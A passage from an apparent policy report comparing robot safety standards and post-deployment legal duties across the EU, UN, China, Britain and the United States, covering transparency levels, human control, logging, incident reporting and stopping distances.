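| ISO 10218-2:2025 | Industrial robot applications and cells | Published February 2025 | Covers operation, maintenance and decommissioning |
| ISO 13482:2014 and revision | Personal care robots; the revision covers personal and commercial service robots | Revision awaiting final approval in June 2026 | Mainly information for safe use |
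| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that balance actively | Committee draft in June 2026 | Not final |
| IEC 63682 | Household robots | Draft issued for comment in January 2026 | Not final |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, chiefly driverless vehicles | Published 2020, revised 2022 and 2023 | Keep the safety case up to date, using safety indicators and other field evidence |
| IEEE 7001 | Transparency of autonomous systems | Published 2021 | At higher levels, logs and explanations of what the robot did |
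| IEEE 7009 | Fail-safe design | Published July 2024 | Covers the use of fail-safe mechanisms as well as their design |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | Published April 2024 | A person or another system can observe the system and intervene |

### Transparency for different audiences

IEEE 7001 treats transparency as the honest transfer of information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form that suits the person receiving it. Winfield and colleagues, who helped to draft the standard, describe five audiences: users, the public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each has its own scale from 0 to 5, and an assessor simply checks whether the feature required at a given level is present. The 2021 draft set these levels for robots:

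| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual explaining how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | The log also includes high-level decisions and follows an open or industry standard |
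| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, but the users' levels are not, so a designer can offer the simulation without the manual.

For the public, level 1 requires a robot to be recognisable as a machine and to identify itself. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Certifiers first get documents showing how the manufacturer tested the system, and at higher levels may get the source code and everything they need to repeat the tests. The levels for lawyers cover the company's records, including its ethical risk assessments.

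Winfield and colleagues imagine a company, nextVac, designing a vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes. The company chooses levels 1 and 2 for users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. The cleaner doesn't log the reasons for its decisions, because it has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, a hospital buying a robot such as Moxi, which has a learned world model, should ask for level 4 for investigators.

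The word "compliant" is almost useless under this standard because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one audience. A robot could comply by having a user manual. Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare statement of compliance would mislead. A buyer should ask for the levels for all five audiences, the evidence for each, and the reasons for not going higher.

Level 3 for users also needs care. In 2021, explaining a robot's actions on request was beyond the state of the art. A language model can now easily produce a fluent explanation, but the explanation may not give the real cause of the robot's action. Winfield and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can make people overconfident in a system. Before anyone relies on the feature, a tester could make the robot stop for several known reasons and compare its explanations with the log.

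### Taking and regaining control

TS 8200 deals with a person's ability to intervene. It is a technical specification, a type of ISO document used when a full international standard may be premature, and it serves mainly as guidance. Under TS 8200, a controllable system must represent its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it, and must accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

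A controller acts through control points, such as a switch, a software function or a receiver for radio commands. In outline, taking control works like this:

observe the robot's state → take over the control points → give an instruction → check that the state has changed → release the control points

Taking over the control points does not by itself change what the robot does. A remote supervisor who clicks "take control" may think the robot has stopped when it is still moving. The designer has to decide what the robot does between the click and the first instruction, and whether the supervisor gets confirmation of the handover.

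ISO/IEC considers control effective only if it works as intended, through the right control points, with acceptable side effects. A command that stops a courier robot as intended may still have an unacceptable side effect if it leaves the robot in front of a fire door.

ISO/IEC defines a safe state as a state that doesn't have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control. This is broader than the usual meaning in robotics, which is a condition, such as a controlled stop, that a robot enters when it can't safely continue. Under the broader definition, a robot moving normally down an empty corridor is already in a safe state. A robot can also be unsafe while working exactly as specified, or safe while failing at its task. Uncertain states count as unsafe, so if a supervisor's screen freezes and nobody can tell what the robot is doing, the supervisor should treat the robot as unsafe.

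If a system cannot reach the requested state, TS 8200 allows it to return to its original state and try again. This makes sense for software that failed to save a file, but a robot that fails to stop should not return to driving. The buyer should therefore specify what happens after a failed stop.

The worst case is an "out of control state", in which the system can't receive or carry out feasible instructions, perhaps because communication has failed. Mint's *All alone with a robot* describes a similar incident at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing, where a humanoid lost its remote connection during a demonstration, fell on its back and kept moving, and staff had to pin it down to switch it off. A second control point on the robot's body helps only if someone can reach it safely.

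TS 8200 leaves important choices to buyers. It allows the controller to be another machine, so a buyer who wants a human to be able to take over has to specify that. It also says control should ideally pass within a "reasonable" time, which a hospital will need to define in seconds. Designers of systems based on deep learning cannot list every state in advance, so even a thorough test of the controls may miss some states.

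### A humanoid at the shop door

Suppose a retailer uses a two-legged humanoid robot to move boxes in its warehouse, and a manager wants it to restock shelves in a shop while customers are there. The robot's hardware and software would stay the same.

The standards have gaps even in the warehouse. According to a proposal published by BSI, ISO needed a new project because ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but leaves out the risks of a robot moving around, ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks but excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. ISO 25785-1 should fill the gap when ISO publishes it.

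| Standard | In the warehouse | In the shop during opening hours |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Relevant to the arms, but not to walking | Stops applying |
| ISO 25785-1 | Should apply once published | Stops applying |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Does not apply | Doubtful, since stacking shelves is not personal care |
| ISO 13482, revised | Does not apply | Should apply once published, as commercial service use |
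| IEEE 7001, IEEE 7009 and TS 8200 | Apply if the retailer adopts them | Continue to apply |

The standard with specific rules for balancing therefore stops applying to the retailer's robot where customers come near it. The revised ISO 13482 considers physical contact between people and robots, but that may not be enough. An IEEE report on humanoids (2025) found that most existing robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without actively balancing. Aaron Prather adds in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that they overlook untrained users. Warehouse workers can learn to stand clear of a humanoid before switching it off, but a frightened customer might press the emergency stop while a child is next to the robot. If the stop cuts the power, the robot could fall on the child.

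ISO 25785-1 defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. A shop floor arguably meets that definition at six in the morning, when the doors are locked and only staff are inside, but not after the shop opens to customers at nine. The simplest option for a retailer is therefore to have the robot restock shelves before opening, and to have staff confirm that no customers are inside before it leaves the stockroom.

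If the retailer insists on daytime work, it should treat the shop as a new deployment. It should ask the manufacturer to confirm in writing that the intended use includes untrained adults and children, then carry out a new risk assessment. The revised ISO 13482 could guide the assessment of contact, and the draft ISO 25785-1 could help with falls, even though a public shop is outside its scope. Staff should also practise taking control with the network disconnected. If the robot goes onto the pavement, the retailer should consult ISO 4448, which covers mobile robots in public areas.

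ISO may eventually narrow the gap. Its *Robotics — Safety requirements* describes a working draft of requirements common to industrial and service robots, including service robots used around people of any age or ability. The retailer can't rely on it much yet because it is still a draft.

### Criticisms and replies

Standards take years to develop and revise. According to *Robotics*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, work on revising ISO 13482 began in November 2021, and the revision was still awaiting final approval in June 2026. IEEE 7009 took seven years from project approval to publication. Humanoids are spreading much faster. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, report that manufacturers shipped about 2,500 in 2024 and are forecast to ship around 82,000 in 2026. ISO 25785-1 is not due until 2028.

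Prather told The Robot Report that standards bodies used to wait until a robot had reached the market, but that there is no time to do that with humanoids. However, drafters who write rules early may base requirements on designs that soon disappear. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, which reduces this problem but largely doesn't solve it for humanoids. A retailer making a decision this year also can't wait for the next review.

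Cost matters less to manufacturers than to outsiders. ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for ISO 10218-2 and 159 francs for ISO/IEC TS 8200, which is 34 pages long. A company buying a robot will hardly notice these prices, but a patients' group trying to judge whether a hospital chose well might need several standards and have no budget for them. IEEE offers an alternative by making selected standards, including 7009, free through its GET Program (IEEE, 2024).

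In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee raises the more serious objection that the revision of ISO 13482 lacks systematic representation of the people whom home humanoids will affect most, especially older adults. If a robot's designers base its predictions on how healthy adults walk, it may wrongly predict the movements of someone who uses a walking frame and pauses halfway through each step.

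Industry needs to be involved because its engineers know how the machines fail. National bodies also invite outside comments, as BSI did with the draft household standard. But commenting on a finished draft gives people much less influence than helping decide what it should cover. Wider consultations can also be biased toward industry. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) identifies five main gaps in standards, based on a workshop with more than 140 industry representatives. The gaps include privacy and workplace safety, but a workshop of older or disabled people might well have produced a different list.

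Lee also argues that ISO 13482 recognises hazards such as unpredictable behaviour but has no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from the way people and robots respond to each other. A robot changes what people do, and their reactions change what it perceives and does next. Narrowing the robot's operating conditions won't solve the problem, because a home robot that is safe only around healthy adults in tidy rooms is not very useful.

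Test methods exist for some of the physical hazards. Winfield and Studley point to ISO/TR 23482-1, a separate document on testing personal care robots. But a collision test can't show whether a resident will stop using the hallway because the robot is often there. In June 2026 IEEE approved a project on safety and trust in relationships between people and robots, which may produce better guidance. For now, a care home could count how often residents use the hallway before the robot arrives, and count again a month later.

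Standards also concentrate on design. ISO 10218-1:2025 does not apply to robots made before its publication, so a factory can have identical-looking arms that meet different editions. This criticism is less fair to ISO 10218-2, which covers operation through to decommissioning, and UL 4600, which requires continuing evidence. It applies most strongly where software learns. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that verifying learning systems remains a research problem, but argue that an assessment is still useful if it exposes what nobody can explain.

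The research available to drafters is also uneven. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less work on cybersecurity, standards and social effects. Buyers can deal with part of the problem themselves through the purchase contract. A certificate describes the version that the laboratory tested, so the contract can require the manufacturer to state, with every update, which certificates still hold and who checked.

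## Meeting legal duties once robots are in service

A contract that requires a robot to meet a standard binds only the buyer and the seller. A law can also protect people outside the contract, such as a visitor in a hospital corridor, and a regulator can enforce it without waiting for the hospital to complain. But none of the jurisdictions compared here has a single law covering all robots. A courier robot is legally a machine, a surgical robot can be both a machine and a medical device, and a driverless taxi is a motor vehicle, so very different duties can apply to robots with similar software.

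Four questions make the laws easier to compare:

1. Who must monitor the robot once it is in use?
2. What records must they keep, and for how long?
3. What must they report, and how fast?
4. Who can order the robot to stop?

Legal duties for robots in service are changing quickly. As of early December 2026, several of the most important European and international rules are final but do not apply yet.

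### Machines at work in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it into service in the EU. It covers courier robots, warehouse humanoids and most other robots at work. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains that the regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Robots sold before that date can stay in use under the old rules, so a hospital may own two identical robots of which only the newer has to keep logs.

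Section 1.2.1 of the regulation's Annex III requires two kinds of log:

| | Five-year log | One-year log |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | All | Those with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy |
| Contents | Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Data on how software safety systems made safety-related decisions |
| Time runs from | The upload | The collection of the data |

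Suppose a manufacturer uploads new safety software to a courier robot on 1 March 2027, and the robot runs over a patient's foot on 1 June. The record of the upload must be kept until March 2032. The record of the robot's decisions at the time of the accident need only be kept until June 2028, although an investigator would probably want it more than the upload record.

The robot has to record its decisions only if it counts as "self-evolving", a term the regulation does not define. A robot that adjusts its own behaviour on the ward surely qualifies. It is less clear whether the term covers a robot whose manufacturer trains a model in the cloud and sends it out as an update, as Diligent does with Moxi, because the robot's software stays fixed between updates. A hospital can avoid this uncertainty by requiring the one-year log in its purchase contract.

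Both logs exist "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine conforms to the annex if a national authority makes a reasoned request. The manufacturer doesn't otherwise have to send them to anyone, and nobody has a duty to read them. The law therefore requires the observing step of the monitoring loop, but not comparing or acting. Manufacturers can keep fuller records for their own purposes, and good manufacturers will do so.

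Another requirement, in section 1.1.9, may be more useful day to day. A machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and keep that information easily accessible at all times. The hospital can therefore check which version a robot in the basement is running instead of relying on a message that the server sent an update.

Self-evolving machines must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible "at all times" to correct them to keep them safe. This is close to a legal version of the control problem. However, the regulation does not specify who must be able to make the correction or how quickly. If a manufacturer goes out of business and nobody else can change the software, its robots will arguably stop meeting the requirement while the hospital still has them.

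### The supervisor's powers

Section 3.2.4 of the Machinery Regulation covers mobile machines that work without an operator's constant attention. Such a machine must, "where relevant", have a supervisory function that lets a remote supervisor stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The function must also alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active.

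The regulation defines the supervision function as "non permanent" surveillance, so that last rule is more naturally read as requiring the equipment and the connection to work whenever the robot does, while letting the supervisor look away until an alert arrives. On that reading, a robot that loses its connection in a hospital lift would have to stop operating. Losing a connection must not create a hazard either, so the designer has to make sure the robot doesn't stop halfway through the lift doors.

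The rules let supervisors give orders only when they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. Read literally, this restriction covers the order to stop, so a supervisor whose camera fails would lose the remote stop when it might matter most. The drafters probably wanted to prevent people from moving machines they can't see. The remote stop is never the only protection, because the robot's own control system must perform its safety functions even while it is carrying out a supervisor's orders.

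### When a manufacturer must speak up

The Machinery Regulation gives manufacturers the main duty to monitor their robots after sale, but defines it loosely. Manufacturers must test samples of machines already on the market "when deemed appropriate" in view of the risks, and keep a register of complaints, faulty machines and recalls "if necessary". They must also keep technical documents for ten years, and an authority can ask for the source code if it needs it to check compliance.

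A manufacturer that has reason to believe a machine does not conform to the regulation must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine also presents a risk, the manufacturer must immediately inform the market surveillance authorities in every member state where it sold the machine. These authorities can order a correction or take the machine off the market.

But the manufacturer has to report non-conformity, not injuries. A robot could meet every requirement and still knock a visitor over and break her wrist, and the manufacturer would have nothing to report under this law. A careful manufacturer would treat the injury as a reason to check whether the robot really conforms, and might find that it doesn't. The manufacturer makes that judgement itself, though, and a company with 200 robots in hospitals has an obvious interest in concluding that they conform.

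### How the AI rules moved

The EU's AI Act of 2024 was supposed to fill this gap. It has duties for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a group that includes AI used for safety in products that need an independent assessment before sale. (A provider is roughly what this report calls a manufacturer, and a deployer is an operator.)

The European Commission's *Article 72*, which gives the amended text of one of these duties, requires a provider to actively collect and analyse performance data throughout an AI system's lifetime, so that the provider can judge whether the system still complies. The provider's monitoring system must follow a written plan, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template. This duty is much closer to post-deployment monitoring than what the Machinery Regulation requires, because the provider must analyse the data as well as store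 it.

The European Commission's *Article 73* covers serious incidents, which include death and serious harm to health. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limits are:

- 15 days for most serious incidents;
- 10 days if someone has died;
- 2 days for a widespread infringement, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

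The 15-day reporting period can start when the deployer learns of the incident. If a hospital takes 12 days to tell the manufacturer about a patient's broken hip, the manufacturer may have only three days left to report it. The manufacturer can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. After receiving the report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. A lawful response to a non-fatal injury can therefore take as long as 22 days, during which the rest of the fleet may keep working. The manufacturer is allowed to act on the first day, and the hospital shouldn't wait for the manufacturer or the authority before acting itself.

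Providers must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. This rule is sensible but can be difficult to follow, because many fleets update themselves overnight. A manufacturer needs a way to hold back one robot's update, or at least preserve the old version, before anyone has decided whether the incident was serious. If it has good reason to correct the other robots quickly, it should tell the authority first.

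In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates and the scope. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emotion recognition, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Because the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk start on the same dates, the monitoring and reporting duties apply to few systems before then.

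For most robots at work, the change of scope matters more. The Omnibus removed machinery from the part of the AI Act where Articles 72 and 73 apply directly. The Commission must instead add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules, including those two articles. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a note from the German occupational safety body KAN, describes the change as a late amendment that was contentious for a long time.

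There was a fair case for moving the requirements out of the AI Act, because a manufacturer of a robot with an AI vision system would have faced two overlapping sets of rules, and filling in the same assessment twice does not make a robot any safer. EUROGIP stresses that the EU is moving the requirements, not abandoning them, but adds that their effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until the Commission writes its rules, a period of more than 18 months, European law will require the robots to keep logs but will not impose the AI Act's duty to analyse field data or report serious incidents.

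*The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, argues that a surgical robot is unlikely to escape the act merely because it contains machinery. The software that limits the force of its arm may count as machinery, but software that recognises tissue is more likely to be part of the medical device. Manufacturers already have to report injuries under medical device law, so for medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights.

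According to Cooley (2026), another law firm, a company can also keep selling an existing model without meeting the new duties if it lawfully sold at least one unit before they start and the design stays materially the same. If the design changes significantly, the full duties apply. This spares manufacturers from redesigning old products, but it also gives them a reason to delay major improvements or describe them as minor.

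### Auditing a robot that cleans ventilation ducts

*Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act* (Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt, 2026) turns the EU AI Act's requirements on risk management, human oversight and post-market monitoring into specific criteria that an auditor could check, and tries them on a robot that cleans ventilation systems in European hospitals.

The robot learns to control itself by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives a score for the results. Engineers usually do much of this training in simulation, since a robot that is still learning can damage itself and its surroundings. But a real duct may have a dented panel, or more dust than anyone modelled, and behaviour that scored well in simulation may then fail. Lucaj and colleagues found that compliance evidence from simulation does not guarantee safety in the real world. They also found that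 existing audit methods are insufficient for such robots, because those methods were designed mainly for software-based AI and supervised learning (learning from labelled examples).

If the evidence before deployment comes largely from simulation, the first months in real ducts are partly a test, and a manufacturer should plan its monitoring accordingly. For instance, it could compare how often the robot gets stuck in real ducts with the rate in simulation, and send a technician with it until the two rates match.

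The audit also had to deal with a learned control policy that is hard to inspect and with responsibility shared by several organisations. Lucaj and colleagues conclude that auditing helps most when it starts early in the life cycle. Because they studied a single case, their work shows that the legal duties can be turned into checkable criteria, but not how much safer those criteria make a robot.

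### Evidence in a claim for damages

Besides regulators, people injured by a robot can take legal action against its manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Sidley notes that the directive treats software as a product and that a manufacturer can be liable even if it complied with the AI Act.

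Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. The directive removes this defence if the defect came from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If a manufacturer learns that its robots fail to detect glass doors and sends no update to fix this, it can't escape liability by showing that the robot worked as well as any other when it was sold.

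The directive also allows a court to order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise.

This is in some tension with the Machinery Regulation's rules on logs, which exist exclusively to show conformity to an authority. A manufacturer might argue that the logs are therefore off limits to a court. I think the better reading is that "exclusively" limits the purpose for which companies must record the data and does not shield the data from a judge, but the courts have yet to decide.

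The time limits don't match either. An injured person generally has three years to bring a claim, but the records of the robot's decisions may be deleted after one. The presumption of a defect would probably not help, because a company can't disclose what it has lawfully deleted. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) argues that machinery, AI and liability law all attach a legal consequence to missing evidence about how a machine behaved, and specifies a separate component to produce that evidence. The argument works well when a company withholds evidence, but less well when the evidence has been lawfully deleted. Anyone hurt by a robot should ask the manufacturer and the operator in writing to preserve the records before the year is up.

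### Road vehicles under approval systems

International rule-makers have given more attention to driverless cars than to other robots. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals, such as Japan and the EU's members. The other text, a Global Technical Regulation, comes under a separate agreement whose members include the United States and China. It isn't binding until a member puts it into its own law.

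According to the summary in UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the companion text requires a manufacturer to have a safety management system, meaning organised procedures for finding and controlling hazards. The manufacturer must test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and write a safety case arguing that the system can do the whole job of driving. After deployment, it must monitor the vehicles and report on them. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that the safety management system must cover the entire life cycle. The framework also includes rules on storing data so that it can be examined after a crash.

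According to session reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the working group explained that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A regulator can measure a car's stopping distance, but no fixed list of tests covers everything a car will meet in ten years of city driving. A company could also tune its software to pass the listed tests.

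The drawback is that approval now depends on somebody's judgement of a long argument. The approving authority needs people who can find weaknesses in a safety case written by a company that knows the system far better than they do. When Switzerland asked whether the requirements on authorities' competence also applied to countries that only receive the vehicles, the British delegate replied that they applied only to those granting approval. That spares smaller countries the expense, but a city may then have many driverless cars that no official in the country is qualified to assess.

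Regulation 185 should take effect in early 2027, since countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, already lists revisions that the European Commission proposed in October 2026, including an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. A bad update, for example, could stop every car of the same type in a city at once.

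China has its own compulsory standard, GB 44721:2026. China's delegate told the UN working party in January that the country's rules build on the draft global text and add more detailed provisions. A separate standard, GB 44497-2024, covers the recorders that store driving data. Under China's recall rules, a manufacturer that learns of a possible defect must investigate at once and report the result to the market regulator, which can order a recall.

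Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how a vehicle drives. A licensed operator oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is in charge. The vehicle must drive as safely as a careful and competent human driver. Assigning responsibility in this way comes close to meeting the tracing condition for meaningful human control, but the Act makes a company responsible, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a person who understands the system.

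The act makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false information, and ministers can suspend an authorisation. Inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame. Unusually, the government must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general and publish reports. Much of the detail, including what companies must record and report, depends on further regulations. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

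### Self-certification in the United States

In the United States, a manufacturer certifies that its own vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and no official has to approve it first. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can check afterwards, investigate defects and order a recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it.

The standards cover things like brakes, lamps and crash protection, so a certificate gives a passenger almost no information about how well the software drives. The law firm Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million NHTSA project to gather data for the first performance standards for automated driving. The Office of Management and Budget also lists a planned rule that would begin by asking the public how NHTSA should assess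 automated driving. Neither is likely to produce a binding test soon.

NHTSA's main source of routine information is the crash reports that companies must file under a standing order, first issued in 2021. The order applies to manufacturers and operators that the agency names, and to crashes on public roads in which the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report a serious crash, such as one in which someone dies, goes to hospital or is hit as a pedestrian. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

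The order does not cover harm that involves no crash. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) quotes an NHTSA letter of 8 July to developers of driverless cars, which described "a clear pattern" of the cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. A car that delays an ambulance without touching it could contribute to a death, but the incident would not appear in the crash reports.

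In late summer 2026, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified its Cybercab, a two-door taxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The audit began as soon as Tesla put the first Cybercabs on the road in Austin, Texas. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*, the audit covers about 1,000 vehicles, all of which Tesla certified itself, though Texas had only 45 registered. The agency wants to see the technical data and find out whether Tesla assumed that some federal standards do not apply to the car.

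Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the brake standard requires a foot pedal, and that NHTSA proposed only in June to drop this requirement for cars without manual controls. Zoox, an Amazon company with a taxi similar to Tesla's, asked for permission instead. In July the agency exempted it from parts of eight standards, including the one on brakes, and let it deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The audit is not a finding that Tesla broke the rules, and Tesla may have a good answer, but its cars will already be carrying passengers when it responds.

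### Approval first or enforcement later

Approval before sale can protect bystanders by letting a regulator find a defect before it hurts someone. It also puts the burden of proof on the company. Under self-certification, NHTSA has to find grounds for acting against a car that is already on the road, and the company may know much more than the agency does.

Supporters of self-certification can reply that approval delays machines that might be safer than what they replace, and that people also die because of delay. They can add that an approval covers only one version of the software, tested at one time, and goes out of date like any other test. American cities have gained far more experience with driverless taxis than they would have if everyone had waited for the UN rules. That experience is a benefit, but it doesn't show that self-certification made the taxis safe. The companies chose where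 and how fast to expand, and their caution may have contributed more to safety than the law did.

The UN rules and European machinery law also differ less than they first appear to. The UN rules don't treat an authority's approval before sale as final, and they rely heavily on monitoring afterwards. European machinery law relies on self-certification more than many buyers realise. For most machines, the CE mark is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product conforms. An outside body has to assess only certain categories, including machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning.

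A regulator's control over deployed robots probably depends most on whether it can change the terms without first proving that something is defective. The Zoox exemption gives NHTSA this power. According to Hunton, the agency can issue "operational authorizations" and update or expand them as the technology matures. If the taxis had trouble at night, the agency could in principle adjust what they may do. It has no such arrangement with a company that certifies its own cars and needs no exemption. NHTSA had also proposed AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme for automated vehicles, but withdrew it on 26 June 2026.

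I would put less weight on the initial approval than on the regulator's power to see field data, narrow the conditions of use, and suspend operation afterwards. Approval systems tend to include these powers because a company that needs permission has to accept its terms. A country that lets companies certify their own robots could create the same powers by statute, and it has good reason to because the robots change every month.

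### Robots that nobody has to report on

Some robots, such as American pavement delivery robots, fall outside all of these rules. They are not built primarily for roads, so federal law does not class them as motor vehicles and the crash order does not cover them. A city can require reports as a condition of a permit, but where it doesn't, there is no robot-specific duty to tell a regulator when a robot knocks down a pedestrian.

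A courier robot in an American hospital is in much the same position. If it injures a nurse badly enough that she is admitted to hospital, her employer must tell the workplace safety agency within 24 hours, but this duty doesn't cover visitors. The federal rules on medical devices and consumer products don't fill the gap, because a robot that carries blood samples is usually neither. By contrast, makers of robots sold for home use must report defects that could cause serious injury, because those robots are consumer products.

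In Europe, the Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use and machines specially designed for the police or the military. General consumer law partly covers home robots and includes a duty to report serious accidents. Until the new requirements take effect, machinery law does not require a report when a conforming workplace robot covered by the regulation injures someone, though national rules on workplace accidents may require one from the employer. Inspectors learn from these reports that somebody was hurt at work, but the reports rarely produce a count of how often one model of robot hurts people across 25 hospitals.

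Regulators rarely learn of near misses anywhere. The AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, and the American order requires reports of crashes, so when a robot stops five centimetres from a child, the only record is on its manufacturer's computers. Manufacturers could report a yearly rate of near misses per thousand hours of operation. This would fit on one page, while individual reports of every near miss would overwhelm regulators with trivial detail.

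*Embodied AI (2025)* argues more broadly that existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles are insufficient for AI systems that act in the physical world, citing risks such as mass surveillance as well as physical harm. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* is less critical of the Machinery Regulation, arguing that a minimum level of safety is a reasonable foundation even though the law does not regulate robots comprehensively. In practice, a hospital buying robots now can write the missing duty into the contract by requiring the manufacturer to report injuries at any of its sites within, say, five days, and near misses every month.

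| Law | Who must monitor | Records | Reports | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | Manufacturer, where the risks justify it | Updates and interventions for five years; decisions of self-evolving systems for one | Risky non-conformity, immediately | National market surveillance authorities |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk AI outside machinery, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider, throughout the system's lifetime | Monitoring plan and field data | Serious incidents within 2, 10 or 15 days; only rights breaches for medical devices | National market surveillance authorities |
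| UN Regulation 185, expected in force early 2027 | Manufacturer | Safety case and stored driving data | Results of in-service monitoring | Authority that approved the vehicle |
| China, road vehicles | Manufacturer | Driving data in a recorder | Possible defects, after an immediate investigation | Market regulator |
| Great Britain, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorised company and licensed operator; government monitors overall performance | Left to further regulations | Left to further regulations | Transport ministers |
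| United States, road vehicles | Manufacturers and operators named in the crash order | No federal standard for logging the software's decisions | Serious crashes within five days, others monthly; defects within five working days | NHTSA, through a recall; some states, through permits |
| United States, pavement and hospital courier robots | Nobody, under federal robot-specific rules | None | None specific to robots; employers report serious injuries to workers | Usually the operator; a city, if it issues permits |

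## Detecting danger on board and bringing the robot to a safe state

Reports reach a regulator only after an accident has happened. A robot has to control its braking on board because any delay increases the distance it travels before stopping.

Suppose a courier robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. It needs 0.3 seconds to detect a person and apply the brakes, which then slow it by 1 metre per second every second.

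distance while reacting: 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 m

distance while braking: 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1) = 1.125 m

total: about 1.6 m

That is enough if the person stands still. But stopping takes 1.8 seconds, and a pedestrian walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.7 metres in that time. The robot must therefore react when the gap is about 4.3 metres.

If a computer in a distant data centre makes the decision, the network might add half a second. The robot and the pedestrian approach each other at 3 metres per second, so the robot would have to react 1.5 metres earlier, when they are 5.8 metres apart. If the connection fails, the robot receives no order.

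### Turning operating conditions into limits

The 4.3-metre figure assumes a dry floor and a pedestrian who isn't running. If a wet floor halved the robot's braking force, the robot would have to react at about 7.7 metres. Assumptions like these belong in the robot's operating conditions, which are the places, weather, speeds and tasks that its approval covers. For vehicles, engineers call these conditions the operational design domain.

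*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous places such as radioactive sites, recommends listing the hazards of the environment and defining each task by its expected inputs, outputs and possible failures. It also recommends checks while the robot runs, because the environment may not match what the designers assumed. A runtime monitor is software or hardware that makes these checks and intervenes when the robot crosses a limit.

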